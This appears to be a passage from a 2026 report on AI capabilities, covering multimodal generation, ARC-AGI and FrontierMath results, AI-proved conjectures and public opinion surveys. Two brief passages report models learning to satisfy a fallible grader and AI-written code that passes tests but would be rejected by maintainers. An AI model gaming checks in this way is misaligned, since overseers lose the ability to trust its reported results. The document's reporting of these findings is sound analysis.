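Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on 2026 models, so whether the paradox still holds is partly a guess. GPT-4o showed it clearly in June 2025, when it drew Marcus's five characters wrongly and then misread its own picture. But models have become much better at reading pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro is as good at solving algebra problems shown in pictures as it is at solving those written in words.

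*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* found evidence of the opposite gap. Models that handle both text and images often could not draw something they could work out in words, such as the number of objects given by a sum. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, most of the difficulty disappeared. Generation and understanding therefore seem partly separate in these systems, and either can be stronger, so the quality of a picture is weak evidence of whether the model understands what it was asked to draw.

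### Whether making pictures helps with reading and reasoning

If one network learns both to make pictures and to use language, practice at one might improve the other. Models like Meta's Chameleon predict images piece by piece, as they do text. A separate program first cuts a picture into small squares and replaces each square with the number of the closest match in a fixed list of visual patterns. Chameleon uses 1,024 of these numbers for each picture, and its list has 8,192 patterns. Another program turns the numbers back into pixels.

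The same weights process text and image tokens, so every part of a picture can depend on the whole caption, including its word order. But understanding pictures and generating them also compete, because generating a picture of a dog requires details, such as the position of each hair, that recognizing the dog does not. For this reason, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave its Janus models separate visual systems for the two tasks.

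In *MetaMorph*, published in December 2024, Shengbang Tong and colleagues at Meta and New York University tested how much learning to understand images helps a language model generate them, and vice versa. They trained the model on different mixtures of examples of the two tasks. Each task helped with the other, but understanding examples improved both abilities more than generation examples did. A model that already understood images well needed only about 200,000 examples to start generating them.

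*Liquid*, another paper from that month, found that training one model on both text and image generation made it worse at each than a specialised model, but that the gap shrank as the models got bigger. This is reassuring for companies that want one model for everything, but it doesn't show that learning to generate images improves a model's language ability.

Pictures may be more useful as a way of thinking. In *Visual Planning* (2025), Yi Xu and colleagues trained a model that used no text. It solved small mazes and similar puzzles by producing a series of pictures, each showing the next move, and did better than models of similar size that planned in words. The puzzles all involved moving around a grid, which is more natural to show in pictures than to describe in sentences, so the result may not carry over to law or algebra.

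*Apple-π* gives some evidence that understanding helps generation. Models that combine the two scored higher on its physics tests than pure video generators, which the paper attributes to their stronger understanding. The models also differed in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive.

These experiments suggest that learning to understand improves a model's drawing more than learning to draw improves its understanding. That fits the caption tests, in which pictures improved a great deal once OpenAI moved image generation into a language model. It also suggests that better pictures often result from progress in general ability and only occasionally cause it. However, most of the models in these experiments were small, and the leading companies do not publish such comparisons.

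### Whether text and images lead to the same place

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained only on text and networks trained only on images come to represent the world in much the same way. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows of real things. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the hypothesis, pictures, texts and sounds are all projections of one underlying reality, and models of every kind come closer to a shared representation of it as they become larger and more capable.

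To measure this, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then looked at which other items each model placed nearest to a given one. The two models agree if, for example, the vision model places a picture of a beagle near certain other pictures and the language model places the beagle's caption near the captions of those same pictures. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but even the best pairs had only about 16 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours in common. Chance would give about 1 per cent among the 1,024 items, so the agreement is real, but the models are still far from representing the world in the same way.

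Critics have since found that some of the apparent agreement comes from how researchers measure it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relays an argument by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more room for accidental correlations, which can look like convergence. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, by a common measure of similarity, untrained language models with random weights were more alike (0.86) than trained ones (0.61). The untrained models' shared design was enough to make them look similar.

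*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) corrected for such effects and found that part of the claim still holds. As models that handle images and text get larger, they agree more about which items are related. They agree much less about how far apart the items are, and this agreement grows less with size.

It is also unclear what the models are converging on. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared 58 models and found that other kinds of models move toward language models more than the reverse. It concludes that the models are converging on the structure that language gives to experience, not on reality itself. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models resemble each other in how they process a question, but not in how they get from the question to an answer. The resemblance was greatest on hard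 problems, where their reasoning failed.

The best evidence for convergence comes from an intervention like the one on Stable Diffusion. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identifies the internal direction that makes a model more likely to produce a given word, then looks for a single rotation that aligns these directions in two models. A rotation fitted on some words also worked approximately for others. Researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's internal representation of one region of an image. The vision-language model then named a different object in that region but not elsewhere. However, this model had also been trained on text, so the result is weaker evidence than a match between a model trained only on images and one trained only on text would be.

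Even if text and images led models to exactly the same representation, that would not settle whether image generation matters for AGI. Training on images should then help a language model, because it provides more evidence about the same world, but it should also add little that the model couldn't learn from enough text. If images add little, that undermines LeCun's prediction that text could never teach a model how objects move on a table, and it would explain why a company could do well without generating images. Most of the vision models in this research also learned to recognise images rather than generate them, so the findings bear more on recognition than on generation.

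### What the laboratories chose

AI companies never have enough computing power, so how they use it is some evidence of what they expect to be useful. Anthropic, whose models led general rankings in November 2026, does not offer an image generator. O'Shei (2026), in *Code generation beats diffusion for technical graphics*, reports Simon Willison's remark that this looks like an obvious gap in its products. Claude models draw by writing code instead, often in SVG, a format that describes a picture as shapes with coordinates. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a tool for animated explanations in *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude*. The company does not seem to have publicly explained why it offers no image generator.

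Anthropic's success is good evidence that a company doesn't need to sell an image generator to build a leading general model, but weaker evidence that images don't matter. Claude models can read pictures, and the rankings consist mostly of text and code tasks, which are the least likely to benefit from drawing. Writing SVG is arguably a better test of understanding than generating an image by diffusion, because the model has to specify where everything goes. Bubeck and colleagues used the same idea when they asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in code.

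OpenAI had the opposite policy for a while. When the company released Sora 2 in September 2025, *Sora 2 is here* (OpenAI, 2025) called systems that simulate the world "critical for training AI models that deeply understand the physical world". Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, dates OpenAI's shutdown of Sora to March 2026 and says that Sora used too much computing power. The product itself ended on 26 April.

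According to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*, OpenAI dropped both the Sora model and its video-sharing app as part of wider cuts to "side projects" that needed many servers, while Google and xAI kept working on video. As the title indicates, OpenAI has since planned to bring Sora back. It also kept image generation in ChatGPT. Dropping Sora shows that OpenAI did not consider video essential to its short-term progress, but it doesn't show that the company had changed its mind about the long term. An app for sharing funny clips can be a poor use of servers even if simulating the world is a good research goal.

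Google DeepMind has gone furthest in treating video as part of the path to AGI. When it presented Genie 3 in August 2025, it described world models as a key stepping stone to AGI because they could provide an unlimited supply of simulated environments for training agents. Genie produces a scene that a user or an agent can move around in, and generates each moment in response to their actions.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains how the original Genie learned this from ordinary video, which has no record of anyone's actions. Developers first trained one part to compress video frames and restore them. They then trained a second part to work out what kind of action would explain the change from one frame to the next, and a third to predict the next frame from the previous ones and that action. Although the actions were unlabeled, each came to have a consistent effect,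 such as moving a character to the left.

Genie is closer than Sora to what LeCun means by a world model because it predicts the results of different actions, though it does so by generating images, which he advises against. It also gives generated video a use that doesn't depend on how impressive it looks, since an agent could practise in Genie's worlds as AlphaGo practised by playing against itself. But AlphaGo practised under the exact rules of Go, whereas an agent in a generated world would also be trained on the generator's errors, such as candles that appear out of nowhere. How useful such worlds are will depend on whether what agents learn in them still works in the real world.

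## Whether language models can solve problems unlike those they were trained on

When a language model practices mathematics or programming, a computer can check its answers against exact rules, which largely avoids the errors found in generated worlds. Developers have relied heavily on such checks to train language models since 2024, and the most striking evidence that the models can solve new problems comes from these two fields. People therefore disagree about whether the models can handle novelty in general or have a narrower ability that depends on the checks.

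### Practice with an automatic check

In each round of this training, the model writes several attempts at a problem, each with its own chain of thought. A program then checks the attempts, for example by comparing the final number with the known answer, running the code on tests, or passing a proof to Lean. It gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

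DeepSeek's version, which it used for R1, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the attempt, including those in any useless steps, because the program doesn't identify which steps led to the right answer. Over many problems, though, useful steps appear more often in right answers.

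If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in eight attempts only about 8 per cent of the time. Developers therefore need many problems of suitable difficulty and a fast, reliable way to check the answers. Mathematics and programming supply both. History essays and business plans have no such check, because good judges disagree about them and take a long time to consult.

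Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University questioned in April 2025 whether this training creates any new ability. Their trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had hundreds. Yue's team concluded that the training had made the models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve, but had not expanded the range of problems they could solve.

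That may be right about the fairly small models they tested, but it matters less for long arguments. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors implies that a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing a long proof. Making a model more reliable at familiar steps can therefore let it find proofs that the base model would never have found in practice.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

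Chollet views intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, and he designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to test directly whether a solver can handle new problems. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a very small example, with R for red, G for green and B for blue.

| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | New grid | Answer |
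|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R · · | · · · | · G · | · · · | B · R | · · · |
| · · B | · · · | · R · | · G · | · · · | B · · |
| · · · | R · B | · · · | · R · | G · · | G · R |

In both examples, squares fall until they reach the floor or another square. The rule can't be to move every square the same distance, because in the first example red moves down two rows and blue moves down one. Moving every square to the bottom row would fit the first example but not the second, where green stops on top of red. In the new grid, red falls to the floor and blue lands on green.

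The real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. The rules vary from one puzzle to the next, so memorising old puzzles is of limited use, though practice on similar ones helps. In a New York University study, people solved an average of about 64 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in version 1.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, has made them harder twice. The puzzles in version 2, from March 2025, often require combining several rules. The average person in ARC Prize's trials solved 60 per cent of them, and at least two people solved each puzzle. Version 3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and people can solve all of the games.

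| Version | System | Score (per cent) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o, 2024 | 5 | – |
| 1 | Preview of o3, December 2024 | 88 | About $4,500 a puzzle |
| 1 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 90.5 | About $12 a puzzle |
| 2 | Best systems at launch, March 2025 | Under 5 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, November 2025 | 45 | About $77 a puzzle |
| 2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | 85 | About $14 a puzzle |
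| 3 | GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 0.43 | – |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, with its own notes | 62.7 | $26,098 for the test |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9 | $18,817 for the test |

The largest jump is on ARC-AGI-3. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded attempts by those two models. In one common failure, a model correctly saw what a move did but misunderstood how the game worked as a whole. A few months later, Astra was solving nearly every game, and efficiently.

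ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles. With OpenAI's memory features and the highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way.

Astra's two scores on version 3 differ mainly because the two set-ups preserved different amounts of its earlier work. In the standard test, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other set-up also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long histories. Both scores are far higher than 0.43, but the gap between them suggests that the ability to learn a new game depends a lot on how well the surrounding software preserves what the model has worked out.

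In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze, extended the program to predict guards' movements, and compared the predictions with what happened. LeCun's complaint that today's agents act without working out the consequences does not fit that run.

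People were still far cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its players about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more if they completed it. At that rate, the money spent on Astra's best run would have paid people to complete more than a thousand games, far more than the test contains.

Practice may explain part of the improvement. ARC Prize had published sample games in March, and a developer could have built thousands of similar ones to train on. The games in the official test were not public, though testing a company's model involves sending them to its servers. ARC Prize considers the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

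### Mathematics with hidden answers

FrontierMath tests a different sort of novelty, using problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps them private. Every problem has a definite answer that a program can check. The hardest set, Tier 4, has research-level problems that might take a specialist days or weeks to solve.

| System | Tier 4 score (per cent) |
|---|---|
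| Best at launch, July 2025 | About 5 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, on a revised set | 97.6 |

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath Tier 4 and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48. If that access had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI holds back. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved seven of the problems OpenAI could see (25 per cent) and eleven of the 20 it could not (55 per cent). With so few problems, the difference may be due to chance. Similarly, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were among the 20 held back.

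Astra's score is so high that leaked answers could have made little difference to it. Vellum, a company that sells AI tools, lists it alongside 87.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 73.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. All three scores fit a set of 41 problems, of which Astra would have missed one. If the revised set still includes problems that OpenAI has never seen, Astra must have solved nearly all of them.

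However, FrontierMath problems have known answers, and the grading program checks only the final answer, which a model could reach by a lucky guess or a flawed argument. Open problems avoid both weaknesses when the model has to write a full proof and a computer checks it.

### Problems nobody had solved

A model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had written, but it may have read one that the people posing the problem didn't know about. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had only found published solutions that the keeper of a list of Erdős's problems had missed. Unpublished human work can raise similar doubts. When OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, rumours were already circulating among mathematicians about where the proof had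 come from. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

Neither explanation could account for most of the results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, which covered 372 open problems across most broad areas of mathematics and all came from one internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses the release. OpenAI considered 63 per cent of the problems fully solved and had proved special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

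The model made progress on roughly 9 per cent of the approximately 4,000 problems it tried. That rate is remarkably high for problems that specialists had failed to solve, though it would be low for an exam. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI was evidently not preparing a special system for each problem.

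Christopher Sogge's 1991 local smoothing conjecture is, roughly, that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model proved it in every dimension on 18 October. The model's main new idea was an auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day, then consulted outside experts about how to publish. The model produced the proof itself, though people had posed the problem and built the theory around it.

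OpenAI also announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, with a Lean proof. The hypothesis is, roughly, that no program can solve a basic kind of logic problem much faster than by brute force. Hundreds of papers had assumed it. Repeating what experts had written would have given the answer that the hypothesis was probably true, so the disproof is especially good evidence that the model had not memorised its answer.

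People did more of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain numbers, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. Earlier in the year, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove it. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. By October, AI had also proved that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line. Aaronson says this result already has most of the hypothesis's consequences for number theory.

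*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the final stage. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude toward the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. The suggestion from Claude that amazed him most was to link together a huge number of mathematical transformations called theta lifts, √X of them for a sum of length X. Alpöge works for Anthropic and is the main source on who contributed what, but he credits himself with a real part in the discovery.

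Readers don't have to take his word that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement. Several separate programs also checked the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 modules passed.

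A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight (length, for example) that connects every point in a network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, 2026) gives a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. The best earlier method of this kind was slower by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which is at most about 4 for any network that could exist. The gain is therefore theoretical, but researchers had wanted it for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, spent roughly two years on the problem.

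Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had produced all the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked its argument, then simplified and clarified it. Another AI-assisted paper, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), cited their result two days later and came with its own Lean proofs.

OpenAI's October release contains 372 results from 4,000 candidates, so its solved problems are partly the ones AI happened to find easy. The Riemann hypothesis wasn't picked out in this way, because people had named it as a test for decades. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who makes this point and adds that a week earlier forecasters still didn't expect a proof until 2035. Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", but his argument gives no reason to expect the same success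 on problems that can't be definitely tested.

### Whether skill carries over

Researchers have tested whether training in mathematics or code improves other abilities, mostly on small models with public weights. Code seems to help. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere found that models pre-trained on text and code scored up to 8 per cent higher on reasoning in ordinary language, and up to 4 per cent higher on general knowledge, than models pre-trained on text alone.

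Whether training on mathematics improves a model's performance on other tasks depends on the training method. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than twenty models that developers had tuned for reasoning, and found that most had gained little outside mathematics. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using two methods. Reinforcement learning also improved its performance on other tasks, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at them.

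Also in 2025, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning on six kinds of problem. The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when it was trained on one of the other kinds. It improved at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables mainly when it was trained on them directly. Cheng's team thought the first three benefited because pre-training had already covered them well. If so, training in one field helps a model use what it has partly learned in another, but helps much less in fields that pre-training barely covered.

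METR measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In November 2025 this was nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but only 27 minutes for tasks that the model completed 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 at a 50 per cent success rate, with a plausible range of 6 to 98 hours because too few of its tasks were long enough for a precise estimate. Models have improved a lot since then, and the original tasks can no longer measure the best of them precisely.

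In July 2025, METR applied the same idea to other fields, with rougher estimates of how long people take. For mathematics, science questions and programming contests, the lengths were mostly between 50 minutes and a few hours. For operating a computer through its screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing about as fast. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly. These measurements are old for such a fast-moving field, but they suggest that models can be improving at many things at once and still be years further along in some than in others.

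### Ng's case that improvement is piecemeal

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning team, thinks this unevenness comes from how developers improve the models. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he rejects both the claim that language models will lead to AGI within a few years and the claim that they are good only for demonstrations.

He accepts that a single model can do a wide range of tasks because it was trained on the public web. Once developers had used nearly all of that material, he argues, further progress became laborious. To make a model good at a particular programming language or area of medicine, they have to find or generate a lot of data and clean it. To teach it to use a web browser, they build simulated environments, called RL gyms, and train it repeatedly on a narrow set of tasks. A person can adapt to a wider range of tasks with far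 less reading and practice.

On this account, a model's successes are better evidence of where developers have put their effort than of a general ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Mathematics is an example, since the leading companies have trained their models heavily on it.

The results of autumn 2026, which came after Ng wrote, weaken his argument in one respect. Nobody could have built a gym in advance for the Riemann hypothesis or for each of OpenAI's 372 problems. The models used general mathematical skills on problems that needed new ideas. Moshkovitz called the central construction in one of the October proofs "alien craziness", and it did not resemble the constructions that specialists had expected to use. Ng could answer that this is generality within mathematics, and that mathematics is itself one very large gym.

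Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is harder for him to explain, because each game has different rules. But the games share a format, and practice on similar games is the kind of preparation he describes. A test in a format that no developer had seen would better distinguish between his explanation and the rival one.

Even if Ng's description is right, progress may not be slow. Ng expects piecemeal improvement, together with models' limited ability to generalise, to keep progress rapid. It could be faster still if AI systems can prepare the data and build the practice environments. The resulting system would be able to do a great deal, but it would not learn an unfamiliar job the way a new employee does.

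### Where checks are missing

Some of Astra's results fit Ng's view. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the score dropped to 39 per cent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Familiar cases had probably inflated the first score, though the rebuilt test may also be harder for other reasons. The second score still shows substantial ability with unfamiliar software flaws, and it is a better estimate of what Astra can do with new ones.

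Results on ordinary office work are similar. Vellum reports that Astra completed 63.9 per cent of OpenAI's internal database migration tasks, which involve moving a company's data from one system to another. The older Sol model completed 42.7 per cent. This is rapid progress, but Astra still failed more than a third of the tasks, so a company could not leave it to do such work unsupervised.

Work that passes an automatic check can also be poor. In March 2026 METR reported that the maintainers of several software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. The code might be badly organised or break something the tests did not cover. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones write better code, but one would expect a gap of this kind from training that rewards passing tests.

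The October proofs show the same thing. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but nothing checks whether a person can follow it. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on which Moshkovitz had worked for most of her career. In texts from that night, quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she said the paper read "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics", with irrelevant citations and claims scattered throughout, and that nobody could read it without help from AI. The model could prove a famous conjecture but was evidently much worse at explaining the proof, which is normally the easier task for a person. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

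Developers are trying to extend reinforcement learning to work of this kind. They can write a checklist for a good answer and have another model grade each attempt against it. This works if grading is easier than doing the task, as it often is. But the grader can be wrong, and the model will then learn to satisfy the grader. Medicine and business are harder still, because the real result may arrive months later and depend on many things besides the answer.

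### How general the ability is

Language models can now solve individual problems unlike any in their training data, though this claim does not extend to entirely new kinds of task. The new proofs establish it beyond reasonable doubt for mathematics and theoretical computer science. They required ideas that the leading experts had not found, and the answer on the exponential time hypothesis contradicted what those experts believed.

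The evidence about unfamiliar kinds of task is good but more limited. Astra learned new games in fewer moves than most people need, which no model could do at the start of the year. But those games gave it immediate feedback and let it try again, and their format had been public for months. The transfer experiments also suggest limits, since practice helped most in fields the models already partly knew.

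There is much less evidence that the models can handle unfamiliar problems in work where feedback is slow and there is no agreed test of success. Much of what people do for a living is like this, and so is choosing which problem to work on. In nearly all of these examples, a person had chosen the problem or it came from a list that people had compiled.

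## How public impressions of AI differ from the research frontier

Very few people have watched a model work on an open problem in mathematics. Most know AI from chatbots, search results and social media, so they judge it on different evidence than researchers and developers do.

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. According to its report, *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29 per cent named chatbots, 8 per cent robots or science fiction, and 7 per cent images and videos. Most Americans therefore do not think first of the picture generators that started the dispute in 2022, though people's first association is a poor guide to what shaped their opinion.

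About half of the adults did not use chatbots, and only 24 per cent used one daily. *Americans and AI 2026*, the main report on the same survey, found that 60 per cent said they read the AI summaries above search results. Since only 49 per cent used chatbots, at least 11 per cent read the summaries but did not use a chatbot. Their main experience of AI may be a paragraph that a search engine has to produce almost instantly and very cheaply, with little room for long reasoning. Only 6 per cent had ever used Claude, whose models led general rankings later that year.

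### The public and the staff of an AI company

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026, asking both groups mostly the same questions. One set of questions asked when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from everyday email to a Nobel-level scientific discovery, whether or not anyone would use it that way.

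The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but very different expectations.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030, on average | 28 per cent | 75 per cent |
| AI will be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030 | 5 per cent | Over half |
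| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26 per cent | 59 per cent |

The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the last row only those who use AI at work.

Only the first row clearly shows a disagreement. AI either will or will not be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, so one group is further from the truth. The other rows are about people's own jobs, and a nurse who expects AI to do little of her work and a programmer who expects it to do most of his could both be right.

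Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. They concluded that the groups probably differed in their experience of what AI can do, rather than in their theories of the labour market.

The survey has several limitations, which 박정환's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes in detail. The public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, so it missed adults who don't use the internet. The staff, who answered an internal poll, earn their living from AI, and many presumably joined the company because they already expected a lot from the technology.

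The public could answer "don't know". The staff could not, though they could skip a question. Between 12 and 21 per cent of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the percentages. Excluding them can't explain the gap. Even if 21 per cent had answered "don't know" on the Nobel question and all of them leaned towards yes, counting them would raise the public's figure only to about 52 per cent.

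When pollsters repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September, the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39 to 44 per cent. Earlier that month, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning that AI could end humanity. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the warning received 142 million views on the social network X. It may have made AI seem more powerful to some people, but the pollsters did not ask what had changed people's minds.

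### Expected benefit and judged ability

Pew Research Center's earlier report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found a wide gap of another kind between the public and AI experts. It is based on a survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and a separate survey of about 1,000 AI experts. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, discussed some of the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* gives the figures for medicine and schools.

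| Expectation | US adults (per cent) | AI experts (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23 | 73 |
| Positive effect on the economy | 21 | 69 |
| Positive effect on medical care | 44 | 84 |
| Positive effect on school education | 24 | 61 |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24 | 76 |
| AI will harm them personally | 43 | 15 |

The table records whether people expected AI's effects to be good, so it doesn't establish that the public thinks AI is less capable than experts do. Someone can expect AI to be both extremely capable and harmful, as some of the people closest to the technology do. VandeHei and Allen report that the head of alignment science at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

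Many of the public's worries assume that AI is powerful. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, and job loss was the most common fear in every state, according to oracore.dev's *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy*. People with this fear presumably think AI will be able to do their work, or at least that their employers will think so. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults that shows a similar pattern. Overall feeling about AI was negative, at 42 on a scale from 0 to 100, yet people expected it to speed up economic growth.

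Most Americans also don't seem to think that AI is standing still. In Pew's February survey, 63 per cent said it was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 per cent said "too fast" in a different poll in October. Yam also said that 36 per cent of the public thought people understated AI's importance, and the same share thought the usual description was about right.

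One of Yam's figures comes closer to a judgement of AI's ability. Seventy-four per cent of experts agreed that AI would make people more productive, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Productivity depends partly on what AI can do, but also on whether employers introduce it sensibly.

### Old models, free models and ordinary questions

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team who later directed AI at Tesla, argued that two groups of people were talking past each other. One group had tried the free version of ChatGPT sometime in the previous year and was still laughing at its mistakes. The other paid for the newest agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research.

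Part of the problem was access. Willison (2026), who quotes Karpathy, gives the example of ChatGPT's voice mode. It ran on a much older and weaker model, though people might assume that an AI they can talk to is the smartest one. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it gave April 2024. Models' descriptions of themselves are not always reliable, but that date fits Willison's view that the model came from the GPT-4o era. Someone who tested AI through voice mode in April 2026 was probably judging technology about two years old.

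Karpathy thought that paying for the best model would not be enough to see how far AI had advanced, because the most dramatic improvements were in technical fields. Search, writing and everyday advice had improved much less noticeably. Companies put most of their effort into technical fields because answers there are easier to check automatically, which helps with training, and because business customers pay more for them.

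An ordinary user can miss a large improvement in a model. If an old model answers 95 per cent of everyday questions well and a new one answers 98 per cent well, a person who asks ten questions a week would get a bad answer about every two weeks from the old model and every five weeks from the new one. Few people would notice that difference, but a programmer would notice on the first day if the same upgrade raised the success rate on their longest tasks from 5 to 60 per cent.

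Karpathy's account does not fully fit the Anthropic survey. If having used old models were the main cause of the gap, the public should have rated present AI well below where the staff did, but it didn't. The eight tasks may have been too coarse to reveal the difference, since the staff did report much larger time savings. Another possibility is that the gap depends on having seen several models in a row. Somebody who tried a chatbot once knows roughly how good it was, but somebody who has used each new version has also seen how fast they improve, so the two might agree about present AI and still expect different things of AI in 2030.

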